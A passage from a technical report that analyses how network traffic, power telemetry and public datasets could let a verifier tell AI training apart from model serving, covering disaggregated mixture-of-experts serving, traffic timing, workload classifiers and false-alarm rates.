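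These results come from a model that leaves out many software delays. Qiu and colleagues checked it by running Meituan's LongCat 2.0 on 160 Ascend 910C cards, 128 for attention and 32 for experts. They tested contexts of 32,000 to 120,000 tokens. As the model had predicted, the unseparated layout was faster for shorter contexts and the separated layout was faster for longer ones. The model's predicted throughput ratios were off by 7% to 10%, so it can't show which layout is faster when the two are close.

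### A test on rack-scale NVLink

Fu, Zhang and colleagues published the most direct comparison, *FastAFD*, in November 2026. They built a separated system for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and compared it with vLLM, tuning both for each model and context length, from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. One four-chip node ran all the experts, and the number of attention nodes varied. The ratios below count every chip, including those that only run experts.

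| Model | Attention nodes per expert node | Chips in the unit | Throughput relative to vLLM on 4 chips | Relative to vLLM's best layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9 to 17 | 40 to 72 | 1.40–1.56 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 to 11 | 24 to 48 | 1.30–1.42 | 1.06–1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5 | 24 | 2.11–2.36 | 0.99–1.16 |

Most of the apparent gain from separating attention and expert layers disappears when vLLM is allowed to spread the experts over 16 or 32 chips, because this frees much of the same memory for caches. The large gains reported for MegaScale-Infer therefore seem to result from the baselines it was compared with. The remaining gain depends on the model. Running Qwen3's experts on separate chips saves a meaningful amount of time because they take long enough to run, while MiniMax's experts are so light that moving them saves little.

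For Qwen3 with 8,000 tokens of context, Qiu and colleagues' model predicted a tie, at 0.99, but Fu and colleagues measured 1.10. The prediction assumed that an unseparated system would do best with its experts spread over all 72 chips. In the test, the unseparated system, vLLM, was fastest with 16, presumably because larger groups have overheads that the model omits.

On this evidence, separation is worthwhile when the experts are large, the network is as fast as NVLink in a rack, and contexts are long enough for one expert node to serve many attention nodes. It can also be worthwhile when two types of chip complement each other at the right prices. Models have been moving toward many small experts, so there is no sign yet of a general shift to separation. New hardware could change that. Fu and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to pair its Vera Rubin racks with Groq LPX accelerators, which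 would run the experts from fast on-chip memory. They calculate an ideal gain of up to 2.48 times per GPU, not counting the cost of the accelerators.

### How the traffic differs from a training pipeline

Liu and colleagues describe the separated layout as a specialized form of pipeline parallelism. In both, activations pass between fixed groups of chips, and data of a similar size comes back. Published figures for Step-3 and for DeepSeek-V3's training allow a rough comparison.

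In Step-3, each of the 16 attention chips handles 128 tokens of a small batch and sends them to both expert nodes in 56 of the 61 layers, three times per decode step. A step takes about 48 milliseconds at the best measured speed. In V3's training, each chip processes 120 sequences per 19.9-second step. The estimate assumes that a chip passes the sequences on one at a time, at two bytes per value.

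| | Step-3, between attention and experts | DeepSeek-V3 training, between pipeline stages |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | two groups | a chain of 16 groups |
| What crosses | activations out, expert results back | activations forward, gradients back |
| One transfer | 0.9 MB out, 1.8 MB back | 59 MB in each direction |
| Transfers per second | about 3,500 to each expert node | about 6 in each direction |
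| Traffic per chip | 6.5 GB/s sent, 13 GB/s received | 0.7 GB/s sent, 0.7 GB/s received |

(The Step-3 column describes an attention chip. An expert chip receives 6.5 GB/s and sends 13.)

Separated serving differs most clearly from a training pipeline in how often data crosses between groups of chips. In a pipeline, data crosses only where the model is split, whereas in separated serving it crosses at every expert layer. A two-stage pipeline would look the same as separated serving on a map of connections, but each token would cause only 29 KB of traffic between the stages, counting both directions, compared with 2.4 MB between Step-3's two groups.

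Decode transfers also differ from training transfers in size. Each training transfer carries a whole sequence of thousands of tokens, and all are the same size, while decode sends about one token per request. In MegaScale-Infer and Huawei's system, the amount each attention chip sends to each expert chip also changes from layer to layer with the router's choices. In Step-3 this amount doesn't change, because every vector goes to both expert nodes.

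The balance between bytes sent and received is a less reliable way to tell serving from training. Step-3's attention chips receive twice as many bytes as they send, which a simple byte counter could detect, whereas pipeline stages in training exchange equal amounts if activations and gradients use the same number format. But MegaScale-Infer's serving traffic is also balanced, because it uses two bytes per value in both directions. Timing also differs, since Step-3's results return in under a millisecond, while the first pipeline stage in training receives gradients only after the batch has gone through all the other stages and back, possibly seconds later.

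The groups can also change. Li and colleagues describe how Huawei's software can turn an attention processor into an expert processor after a failure, by moving its requests elsewhere and loading expert weights from disk. A verifier who has recorded which chips belong to which group would have to allow for such changes.

Under a bandwidth cap, the attention chips and expert chips have to share a pod. If Step-3's 16 attention chips were in one pod and its 16 expert chips in another, the expert pod would send out about 208 GB/s, more than the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for 128 chips in training.

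Running attention on separate chips also does not show that the chips are serving a model. Fu and colleagues tested a variant that moves only the core attention computation to its own chips, which other researchers had proposed for training on long texts. The variant was slower at serving than their own design, but a training cluster that used it would also have two groups of chips exchanging data at every layer.

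## The timing of traffic in training and in serving

Training and serving clusters can send similar amounts of data between similar groups of chips but with different timing. Training repeats one schedule for weeks, while serving traffic varies with user demand. Whether a meter can detect this difference depends on how often it takes readings, because the two look much alike over milliseconds and differ more over seconds and hours.

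### Bursts at every layer

In a model with 58 expert layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, each decode step takes 116 exchanges, a dispatch and a combine for each layer. DeepSeek's users got a token about every 50 milliseconds. Huawei's fastest test took 15 milliseconds per token, close to the lower bound of 14.76 milliseconds for DeepSeek's own chips.

- at 50 milliseconds per token: 116 ÷ 0.050 = 2,320 exchanges per second
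- at 15 milliseconds per token: 116 ÷ 0.015 = 7,733 exchanges per second

DeepSeek splits the requests on each chip into two batches, which doubles both numbers and halves the size of each exchange.

Training also sends a burst at each expert layer, but far less often. In DeepSeek-V3's training, each chip processed 120 sequences per 19.9-second step and held 3.6 expert layers on average. Each layer required four exchanges per sequence, so a chip made about 1,740 exchanges per step, or 87 per second. The table compares this with serving, assuming that chips in training and prefill process 4,096 tokens at a time and that every exchange runs at the network card's full 50 GB/s.

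| | Decode, 50 ms per token | Prefill | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per second | 4,640 | 114 | 87 |
| Data a chip sends in one exchange | 2.5 or 5 MB | 88 or 176 MB | 117 or 235 MB |
| Duration of one exchange | 0.05 or 0.1 ms | 1.8 or 3.5 ms | 2.3 or 4.7 ms |

(The larger figure in each pair is for results on their way back from the experts.)

A meter that took a reading every millisecond could show individual bursts in both training and prefill traffic. Each reading would combine four or five decode exchanges, so decode would look smoother than training. Prefill would still be hard to tell apart from training.

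The gaps between bursts may also be shorter than these figures suggest, because operators overlap communication with computation. For decode, DeepSeek does this by splitting attention into two steps and arranging the work as a five-stage pipeline.

### Why a chip with few requests has to keep pace

Traffic bursts come at nearly the same time on all the chips in a serving unit. Chips that share experts have to keep in step in serving as well as in training, because any chip may still be missing tokens until every other chip has finished its dispatch.

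Chips with no requests run dummy passes because the other chips would wait forever for one that dropped out, according to AWS's *Data Parallelism (DP)*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's chips. According to vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, a coordinator keeps all the chips running as long as any of them has a request. Every few steps the chips check together whether they can all pause.

A 144-chip decode unit with a single user would therefore still go through 116 exchanges per token, but they would carry only about 0.2 GB/s of expert traffic across the whole unit, compared with 2.7 TB/s at DeepSeek's average load. The number of users affects the size of the bursts much more than their timing.

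Chips with unequal loads make one another wait. The difficulty, as Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *NanoCP*, explain, is that attention takes longer when a chip holds more cached tokens, while dispatch and combine take longer when it holds more requests. A scheduler that assigns each request to one chip can balance only one of these. They ran DeepSeek-V3 with its attention layers copied 32 times, at 30 requests per second, 1% of them very long:

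| What the scheduler balanced | What it left uneven | Most copies | Slowest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens | dispatch and combine | 100–500 µs | 1,021 µs | 355 µs |
| Number of requests | attention | 40–55 µs | 540 µs | 184 µs |

In the second case, most copies finished attention in a tenth of the time the slowest one took, then waited for it. To fix this, Chen and colleagues spread the cache of a long request over several chips, which adds some traffic between those chips.

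Prefill has the same problem. Qin, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *CascadeEP* that when eight chips processed prompts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each spent an average of 29% of the running time waiting for others to reach the dispatch. Their software lets experts start on the tokens that have already arrived, but the next attention layer still can't begin until every chip has its results. To use the remaining idle time, a chip that finishes early can copy expert weights from a slower chip and take over some of its work. Weights can therefore move between chips during ordinary serving, and a verifier might mistake this traffic for part of a training run.

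Because the chips wait for one another, the pauses in serving traffic vary from layer to layer with the mix of requests. Training on sequences of equal length gives every chip the same amount of attention work, so the pauses in training traffic should be more even. Nobody seems to have measured whether the difference is large enough to recognize.

### The repeating training step

Over a few seconds, training traffic shows a pattern that ordinary serving would not be expected to produce. Li and colleagues recorded how much data one chip sent during a training step of their largest GPT model, which had 145 billion parameters. The chip alternated between sending data ("on" periods) and computing ("off" periods). If the software divides a batch into $m$ small portions, called micro-batches, the pattern has $2m$ blocks, one for each micro-batch's forward pass and one for its backward pass. Each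 block contains several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline transfer, and their durations stay the same throughout training.

The "on" periods can take up much of the step. In production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips, Li and colleagues found that communication took up to 20% of the time for one model and up to 55% for another. For models without experts, they could calculate which chips would exchange data, and how much, from the model's dimensions and how the software divided the work. If an operator declared both, a verifier could compare the expected traffic with the measured traffic.

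Different kinds of parallelism also produce different shapes on a graph of bandwidth over time. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) profiles one training step of a 7-billion-parameter GPT model on 16 chips, assuming an ideal 400 Gb/s network. Pipeline transfers appear as rectangular bursts that use two links at a time. Gradient synchronization uses up to four links and looks like a staircase, because the backward pass finishes in the last layers first, so the chips that hold those layers start to synchronize earlier. Ye and colleagues say a step typically lasts a few seconds. A step of DeepSeek-V3, which used very large batches, took nearly 20 seconds.

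A verifier wouldn't need access to the chips to find this cycle. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs training steps from network switches' records of each data flow, which include its start time, duration, size, sender and receiver. Flows within a step follow one another closely, so a longer interval marks the boundary between steps. The software labels the flows between two chips as pipeline traffic if they are all the same size within a step, and as gradient synchronization if their sizes vary. Gradient synchronization also marks the end of each step.

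The system has run on a production platform since October 2024. From one minute of records, it identified every training job tested and how each job divided its work, and its reconstructed timelines were off by less than 0.3%. But the platform runs training jobs, so the system only had to identify which chips worked together. Because KV caches vary in size, it would probably label their transfers as gradient synchronization. A verifier would also have to check whether the supposed training steps recur at regular intervals.

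### What "steady" means in the 99% figure

Research on network simulation contains some striking numbers about how regular training is. Long, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, report the share of training that traffic spends in steady states:

| Case | Share in steady states |
|---|---|
| Models without experts, simulated on 128 and 1,024 chips | above 99% |
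| Mixture-of-experts models, simulated on the same numbers of chips | about 97.5% |
| An 18-billion-parameter GPT model, recorded on 256 A100s | 98.82% |

"Steady" describes the sending rate of a flow, which is one transfer from one place to another. When a flow starts, the network adjusts its speed until it no longer causes congestion. Long and colleagues take several readings $R(t_k)$ of the rate over a short interval and count the flow as steady if

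$$\frac{\max_k R(t_k)-\min_k R(t_k)}{\text{mean of the } R(t_k)}<\theta$$

for some small threshold $\theta$. The steady state ends when a flow starts, finishes or changes its route. Part of a network counts as steady only if all its flows are.

A link that alternates between full speed and sending nothing can therefore still have a very high steady percentage, because each transfer settles quickly and then continues for much longer. A figure of 99% doesn't mean that a training cluster sends a constant amount of data 99% of the time. The simulator *HyGra* uses "steady" for longer phases of a training step. With pipeline parallelism, bandwidth rises as the first micro-batches enter the pipeline, stays level while all stages are busy, and falls to zero as the last micro-batches leave. *HyGra* counts only the level part as steady.

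Long and colleagues didn't measure serving, and a high share might not be specific to training, because the measure seems to depend more on the size of the transfers than on their purpose. The transfer of a KV cache of several gigabytes would also settle at a stable speed. A decode chip's 17 KB messages would each take only a third of a microsecond at full speed, which is too short for the network to adjust.

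Long and colleagues also recorded which flows competed for the same links at the same time, which is a better measure of repetition. In the real trace, this happened 65,870 times but in only 1,488 distinct patterns, so each pattern occurred 44 times on average. Serving traffic should repeat itself less if caches of different sizes keep moving between different pairs of nodes. Long and colleagues expect fewer repeated patterns and steady states in public clouds, where unrelated customers share a network.

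### KV-cache transfers as a queue

Serving traffic has no equivalent of the optimizer step that ends each training cycle. Requests join a decode batch whenever there is room and leave when their answers are complete. *SARA* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the batch as a birth–death process, a standard model of a population that grows and shrinks at random.

They treat the KV-cache transfers between prefill and decode as a queue at a single counter. Caches arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the link sends one at a time. If the average cache has size $\bar S$ and the link has bandwidth $B$, the link is busy for a share

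$$\rho=\frac{\lambda\bar S}{B}$$

of the time. This has to stay below 1, or the queue grows without limit. Queueing theorists call this an M/G/1 queue: M stands for random, independent arrivals, G for transfer times with any distribution, and 1 for the single link.

The model rests on several assumptions. Requests come from many independent users, so one arrival doesn't make another more likely. Many prefill machines work in parallel, so their finished caches also come out at random moments. No requests are lost, and cache size is proportional to prompt length. For short chats, Liu and colleagues assume that prompt lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short prompts and few long ones. For agents, they use a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long prompts.

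In the exponential case, the model gives an exact answer for how much bandwidth an operator needs if a share $p$ of the caches must arrive within $\tau$ seconds, including the wait:

$$B\ge\lambda\bar S+\frac{\bar S}{\tau}\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The first term is the average traffic, and the second is spare capacity, which doesn't depend on the number of users. Suppose a service runs Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that average 2,048 tokens (0.27 GB of cache), and 99% of the caches must arrive within a tenth of a second. The spare capacity is then 12.4 GB/s. At 10 requests per second, the average traffic is 2.7 GB/s and the link is busy 18% of the time, compared with 68% at 100 requests per second. A small service therefore sends bursts with long gaps between them, while a large one keeps its links busy most of the time.

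Liu and colleagues' predictions for transfer times closely matched hardware measurements, except for the longest delays, which were rare. The assumption that requests are independent is doubtful for agents, since one task can start several subagents at once. A real system also has many links, and software such as Mooncake starts sending a cache before prefill has finished.

### How large services and full queues flatten traffic

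Random arrivals leave less of a mark as a service grows. Under the same assumptions, the volume of caches that arrive in a window of $T$ seconds typically differs from its average by a fraction $\sqrt{2/(\lambda T)}$:

| Requests per second | 1-second readings | 15-second readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 12% |
| 100 | 14% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1% |

Traffic would vary more if the mix had more very long prompts or if requests came in groups. But a service with a thousand independent requests per second would look almost as flat in 15-second readings as the training runs did in the two-node experiment, where the monitor also took readings 15 seconds apart.

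Decode traffic evens out in the same way. A DeepSeek decode unit has nearly 13,000 answers in progress. If requests arrive independently and none has to wait, that number typically varies by $\sqrt{13{,}000}\approx 114$, or less than 1%. On a single chip with 88 answers, it would vary by about 11% if requests were assigned at random, but DeepSeek uses a load balancer designed to give each decode chip the same number of requests and the same amount of cache. A second balancer evens out the attention work and the number of input tokens in prefill, and a third spreads the work among experts.

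Operators can also smooth the arrival of requests. *Staggered Batch Scheduling* (2025) proposes holding new requests briefly so that the scheduler can divide a group of them evenly among the chips. This might even give the traffic a regular rhythm.

A full queue removes most of the remaining variation, since a waiting request can replace each one that finishes. Traffic from batch jobs, such as summarizing millions of documents overnight, is similarly steady because no user is waiting for an answer and the operator can keep every batch full. The traffic then varies mainly with the lengths of the texts.

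Power measurements support this, but only indirectly. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) recorded the power that chips drew while serving language models. At one request every four seconds, each large change in power coincided with a change in the number of active requests. Prefill used 80–90% of the chip's rated power and decode used 40–60%. In the paper's model, trained on such recordings with a value every quarter of a second, a heavily loaded server typically stayed in a single power state. Power reflects computing and memory use as well as communication, so network traffic could vary while power stays level.

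Even when serving traffic is flat, it lacks the regular gradient synchronization of training. But a lack of random variation is weak evidence of training, especially when the service is large or fully loaded.

### Day and night

Serving traffic varies over the day with users' habits. DeepSeek's figures for February 27–28, 2025 show that V3 and R1 used a peak of 278 nodes, 23% above the 24-hour average of 226.75. If the service had used all 278 nodes for 16 hours, it would have averaged about 124 during the other eight.

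These are counts of machines, not bytes. An operator who removes nodes when demand falls keeps the remaining ones busy, so the daily cycle may be clear in a cluster's total traffic but hardly noticeable on any one node. Software increasingly makes such changes easy. Without a restart, vLLM (2026) can add or remove chips in a running expert-parallel group and move experts between chips as needed.

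At night, DeepSeek gives the spare nodes to research and training. On that day, the spare nodes would have provided about 9,800 chip-hours. At that daily rate, repeating V3's pre-training would take around nine months if DeepSeek used the nodes for nothing else. A verifier who identified a node as a serving machine during the day would therefore have to check it again at night.

Some services have a weaker daily cycle. Traffic would differ less between day and night for a service with users around the world, and DeepSeek's own discounts in quiet hours encourage customers to move work to those times. Training has no daily cycle of its own, but failures and pauses interrupt it, and a developer could create a daily cycle by training only at night.

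### How often a meter has to take readings

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to show a repeating cycle. The next table applies this rule to the systems discussed here. For single transfers, the table gives the reading interval that would show each transfer separately.

| What the meter should show | How long it takes, or how often it recurs | Longest interval between readings |
|---|---|---|
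| Single expert exchanges in decode | every 0.06–0.4 ms | 0.03–0.2 ms |
| Single expert exchanges in prefill or training | every 9–11 ms | about 5 ms |
| Decode steps | every 15–50 ms | 7–25 ms |
| Transfer of a 22 GB cache over four links | 121 ms | about 60 ms |
| Training steps | every few seconds, up to 20 | 1–10 s |
| Daily demand | every 24 hours | a few hours |

Only the differences inside a step need readings taken milliseconds apart or less, and those differences are useful mainly for telling decode from prefill and training. The training step itself is still visible in readings averaged over about a second, and the daily cycle is still visible in readings averaged over an hour. Readings every 15 seconds are too far apart to show any training step in the table, even DeepSeek's.

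The meter's location affects how clearly a training step stands out. On one of DeepSeek's training chips, gradient synchronization adds as much as 27 GB per step to a stream of about 15 GB/s. Sending all of it at once, at 40 GB/s, would take about 0.7 seconds and would roughly double a one-second reading, but it would raise a 15-second reading by only 7%. Many systems also spread synchronization over the backward pass, which would lower the peak further. At the edge of a whole model copy, the 2.7 TB sent in each step would be obvious even in a daily total.

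## Public traces and the classifiers built on them

Most of the traffic rates and timings above are calculations from published layouts. To learn whether a monitor could tell training from serving in a working data center, researchers need recordings of real machines, labeled with what the machines were doing. They can build a workload classifier from some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A fair amount of public data covers training and small-scale serving, but very little seems to exist for large mixture-of-experts models served across many nodes.

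The available records differ in how much they reveal about traffic:

- A request log lists when each request arrived and how many tokens went in and out.
- A job log, kept by a cluster's scheduler, lists how many chips each job used and for how long.
- Chip telemetry is a series of readings of power, temperature, memory use and the like.
- A communication trace lists individual exchanges between chips, with their type and time.
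- Network counters give the total bytes that passed a network card or switch port between two readings.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that a classifier could use measurements from chips or network switches. Nearly all the public data come from chips. LLMPrism uses switch records, but its developers tested it only on training jobs.

### Logs from training clusters

The best-known dataset for classifying workloads comes from a university cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) presents over two terabytes of public records from more than a million jobs over six months. The cluster's GPU section had 224 nodes with two Nvidia V100s each, joined by 25 Gb/s Ethernet. Software recorded each GPU's activity, memory use and power every 100 milliseconds, often enough to show individual training steps. It also recorded PCIe traffic, which may include some of the data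 a GPU sends to other nodes, mixed with data from main memory.

The dataset also gives the type of model for 3,430 of the jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes these as training jobs that the team ran and labelled by hand. The jobs cover ten architectures in 26 variants, and most trained image models. The seven GPU readings supplied for classification do not include PCIe traffic.

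Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme trace is closer to current AI work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes 1.09 million jobs on 4,704 A100s between March and August 2023. The lab's monitoring system recorded both network use and chip telemetry, but only every 15 seconds, the same interval as in the two-node experiment. Each node in the newer of the lab's two clusters has four InfiniBand cards for traffic between chips and a fifth for storage, so a counter on the first four would exclude most storage traffic.

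Acme has no serving jobs because the lab serves its models on a separate cluster. The nearest equivalent is evaluation, where a model answers test questions. On the newer cluster, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but used only 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining used 94%. An evaluation job still isn't much like a busy service. One that tested a model's programming left the GPU idle for about half its time while it loaded data and checked the answers.

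Older traces are less useful. Microsoft's Philly trace from 2017 records network use every minute, but only for training. SenseTime's Helios trace from 2020 also comes from training clusters. Alibaba's PAI trace from the same year covers both training and serving, but the average job requested 0.7 of a GPU, so it contains little data on models spread over many nodes.

Supercomputer centers collect similar telemetry. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) analyzes a month of readings taken every 10 seconds on Perlmutter, a US machine with 7,168 A100s. That interval is too long to show most training steps.

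### Recordings made for research

Researchers who run the workloads themselves know exactly what each trace contains. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected traces of more than 100 workloads on GPUs and Google TPUs for *CCL-Bench 1.0*. Each trace gives the time of every computation and communication event on every chip. A separate file records the model, the hardware and how the software divided the work.

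This is the closest match to what a traffic classifier would need, but the training and serving runs differ greatly in size. The largest training run used 256 A100s on 64 nodes. The mixture-of-experts model in the GPU serving tests has only 16 billion weights and ran on a single four-chip node. It processed fixed batches of prompts, though Ding and colleagues plan to add services with requests arriving over time in a later version.

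Their serving results also suggest that a classifier would need examples from several software systems. With the same model on the same kind of node, communication that did not overlap with computation took 53.7% of the time with vLLM and 38.8% with SGLang.

The files describing each run are public, but anyone who wants a raw trace must first contribute one for the same workload. Ding and colleagues expect some companies to refuse, because a trace can reveal how a cluster is laid out. Size is another obstacle, because a trace from more than 500 chips takes up nearly 100 GB.

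Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power use of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs every 100 milliseconds. The fine-tuning runs in the main collection used four GPUs each, and the serving runs split a model across at most four GPUs. The complete dataset will be available once the paper is accepted.

Wang and colleagues recorded instantaneous power during fine-tuning but a smoothed average, which flattens short peaks, during serving. A classifier trained on their dataset to separate training from serving could therefore score well just by detecting the smoothing. The dataset includes NVLink and PCIe traffic from some GPUs during serving but none from fine-tuning, so it can't be used to compare traffic between the two.

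Some of the serving runs are also more regular than a real service would be. In tests that kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started and finished at about the same time, and power rose and fell in a repeating cycle. Wang and colleagues also ran tests with random arrivals and with recorded user traffic, and these tests should be more useful for a classifier.

### The missing combination

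The main public records of large services are request logs. Microsoft has released logs from its Azure cloud, and researchers use them to test serving systems. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites the 2023 edition, and *Moebius* (2026) cites the 2024 edition. Moonshot has released a log of requests to Kimi. The earlier example of two prompts that began with the same 6,144 tokens comes from that log.

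| Dataset | Machines | Type of record | Training | Serving | Traffic of a mixture-of-experts model served across many nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft, 2017) | 2,490 GPUs | job log, telemetry and network use every minute | yes | no | no, training only |
| Helios (SenseTime, 2020) | 6,416 GPUs | job log | yes | no | no, training only |
| PAI (Alibaba, 2020) | 6,742 GPUs | job log, telemetry | yes | yes | no, mostly very small jobs |
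| MIT Supercloud (2021) | 448 V100s | job log, telemetry every 0.1 s | yes | not among the labelled jobs | no, labelled jobs are all training |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2023) | 4,704 A100s | job log, telemetry and network use every 15 s | yes | no | no, serving runs elsewhere |
| Azure (Microsoft, 2023 and 2024) | – | request log | no | yes | no, requests only |
| Mooncake (Moonshot) | – | request log | no | yes | no, requests only |
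| CCL-Bench (Cornell, 2026) | up to 256 A100s, also TPUs | communication trace, every event | yes | yes | no, GPU serving of such a model used one node |
| LLM-PowerTrace (2026) | up to 4 GPUs per model | telemetry every 0.1 s | yes | yes | no, runs too small |

None of these datasets records the traffic between nodes while a large mixture-of-experts model is serving users. Two other sources may fill part of the gap. DeepSeek has published profiler recordings of its software. A profiler usually captures a few steps in detail, so these recordings could show bursts within a step but not how traffic changes over a day. The Alibaba trace that Yoon and Yu used records how long KV-cache transfers took in a live service, but converting those times to bytes requires knowing the bandwidth.

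### From requests to traffic

A request log can't fill the gap without assumptions about the serving system. Take the second Kimi request, with a 6,472-token prompt and a 26-token answer. The earlier estimates for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s give about 3.7 MB of traffic between nodes for each prompt token computed, 70 KB of cache per prompt token, and 10 MB for each generated token. The same line in the log could then mean very different amounts of data on the scale-out network:

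| Serving system | Data for this request |
|---|---|
| All the work stays inside one node or one rack-scale machine | about 14 KB of text |
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, first 6,144 tokens already cached | about 1.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, nothing cached | about 25 GB |

The highest figure is almost two million times the lowest. Mooncake's log at least shows which parts of a prompt match earlier prompts, so a researcher can estimate how much was cached. The Azure logs give only arrival times and token counts, so the amount cached is also unknown.

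Researchers can also replay a log on their own system and measure the traffic. *MoEless* (2026), which presents a serving system for mixture-of-experts models, took arrival times and token counts from Azure and drew prompts at random from other datasets. This is a sensible way to test speed, but the router chooses experts according to the text, so the chips that received the most data in the replay may differ from those that did in the original service. Creating the missing recordings would also require a system of realistic size, such as the 18 nodes in one of DeepSeek's decode units.

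### Two classifiers and their test sets

*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) used the labelled MIT jobs to identify which type of model a GPU was training. The researchers divided each GPU's readings into 100 or 1,000 periods and calculated the average or standard deviation of each. Standard machine-learning methods then identified the model type correctly at least 95% of the time. Accuracy was 90% when they used only a stretch from the middle of each job.

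How well a classifier performs depends on which part of the job it is given. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the best result was 93% for a minute from the middle of the job but 83% for the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model.

Weiss and colleagues got the 95% figure by splitting the data by GPU, and the 3,430 jobs had 19,481 GPU recordings. Recordings from the same job could therefore fall on both sides of the split, making the test easier than recognizing a new job. They also don't specify whether the classifier had to distinguish the ten architectures or all 26 variants. If it was the ten, always answering "U-Net" would be right for about 42% of the jobs. More importantly for verification, every labelled job was a training job, so the result doesn't show whether telemetry can distinguish training from serving.

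Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested that distinction directly. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200:

| Workload | Runs |
|---|---|
| Training | 867 |
| Serving and other inference | 352 |
| Other work, such as rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling | 185 |

Their classifier takes nine measurements every second, including power, memory use and PCIe traffic, and classifies them in 30-second windows. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. No run had windows in both the training and test sets, so this was a stricter test than the one by Weiss and colleagues.

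Neither test set included serving across several nodes. Rahman and Tajdari included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but their largest machines had eight GPUs. In a decode unit like DeepSeek's, each chip sends about 18 GB/s to experts on other chips, usually through PCIe to a network card. The classifier's PCIe readings should show this traffic clearly, but its training data included no such serving, so nobody knows which label it would assign.

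They write that the classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of training runs that split a model's weights across several GPUs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier could only have recognized this traffic through its effects on those readings.

A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50%. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy exceeded 99%. More varied training data solved the problem for hardware and might do the same for serving layouts, if recordings of enough different layouts existed.

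Other measurements also work in small tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites a study by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a classifier identified training with 97% accuracy from the electric current of one GPU alone, even for types of model it had not seen. Any of these classifiers can become less accurate when an operator tries to mislead the monitor.

### Recording a baseline during an inspection

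Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to get labelled data from the operator's own machines. An inspector reviews the code to confirm that some chips are serving a particular model, and records their power draw during the review as a baseline. After that, the inspector only needs to check that the power draw stays close enough to the baseline, without seeing the code again.

A baseline removes the need for a public dataset that covers every possible layout. It also lets verification rest on whether the chips are still doing what the inspector saw, which is easier to determine than whether they are training. However, it requires temporary access to the code, which the bandwidth cap was meant to avoid.

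Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 GPU running a small language model with 168 million weights. A probe around the power cable recorded the current. Software compared each new five-second window with a baseline of decode, prefill and idle time, and scored how unusual it was. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The monitor reliably flagged ordinary training. In 8.8 hours of permitted activity, it raised one false alarm, which occurred while the GPU was idle.

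The baseline has to include everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left prefill out, the monitor flagged every window of prefill. With a baseline of decode alone, it was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. An inspector would quickly notice that many false alarms, and can check for the opposite mistake, a baseline so broad that it misses training, by running a known training job to see whether the alarm goes off.

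For a large service, the list of permitted work would be long. Operators switch nodes between prefill and decode, copy experts from one chip to another and load new weights. They also change their layouts, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its first month. An inspector might have to record a new baseline after each change, or agree with the operator in advance on a set of layouts and record a baseline for each.

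Kimpson's final test covered a single day. The baseline came from earlier days and the alarm threshold from recordings made the day after, so the test provides little evidence of how long a baseline remains valid. The test also measured electrical current rather than network traffic. The same method should work with network counters at the edge of a serving unit, but would need a recording long enough to include busy and quiet hours.

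### How a good classifier produces mostly false alarms

Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 nodes are serving models, but ten of them are training. A verifier checks each node once, with the error rates Rahman and Tajdari report for their classifier, which detects 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work.

| | Nodes | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 9.9 |
| Serving | 990 | 30.3 |

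The verifier gets about 40 alarms, and three quarters of them are false. In general, if a share $p$ of the nodes is training, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of training nodes and a share $f$ of the others, the probability that a flagged node is training is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

If ten of 1,000 nodes are training, 25% of the nodes the classifier flags are actually training nodes. If only one is, that share falls to 3%, even though the classifier is just as accurate.

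Checking flagged nodes a second time would help a great deal if the classifier's errors were independent, but they probably aren't. With independent errors, fewer than one of the 990 serving nodes would be flagged twice on average, and 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a service that looks like training in one half-minute will probably look like training in the next. Errors are probably also correlated across nodes that work together. If the classifier mistook a 144-chip decode unit for training, it could flag all 18 of the unit's nodes at once and keep flagging them for as long as the service ran.

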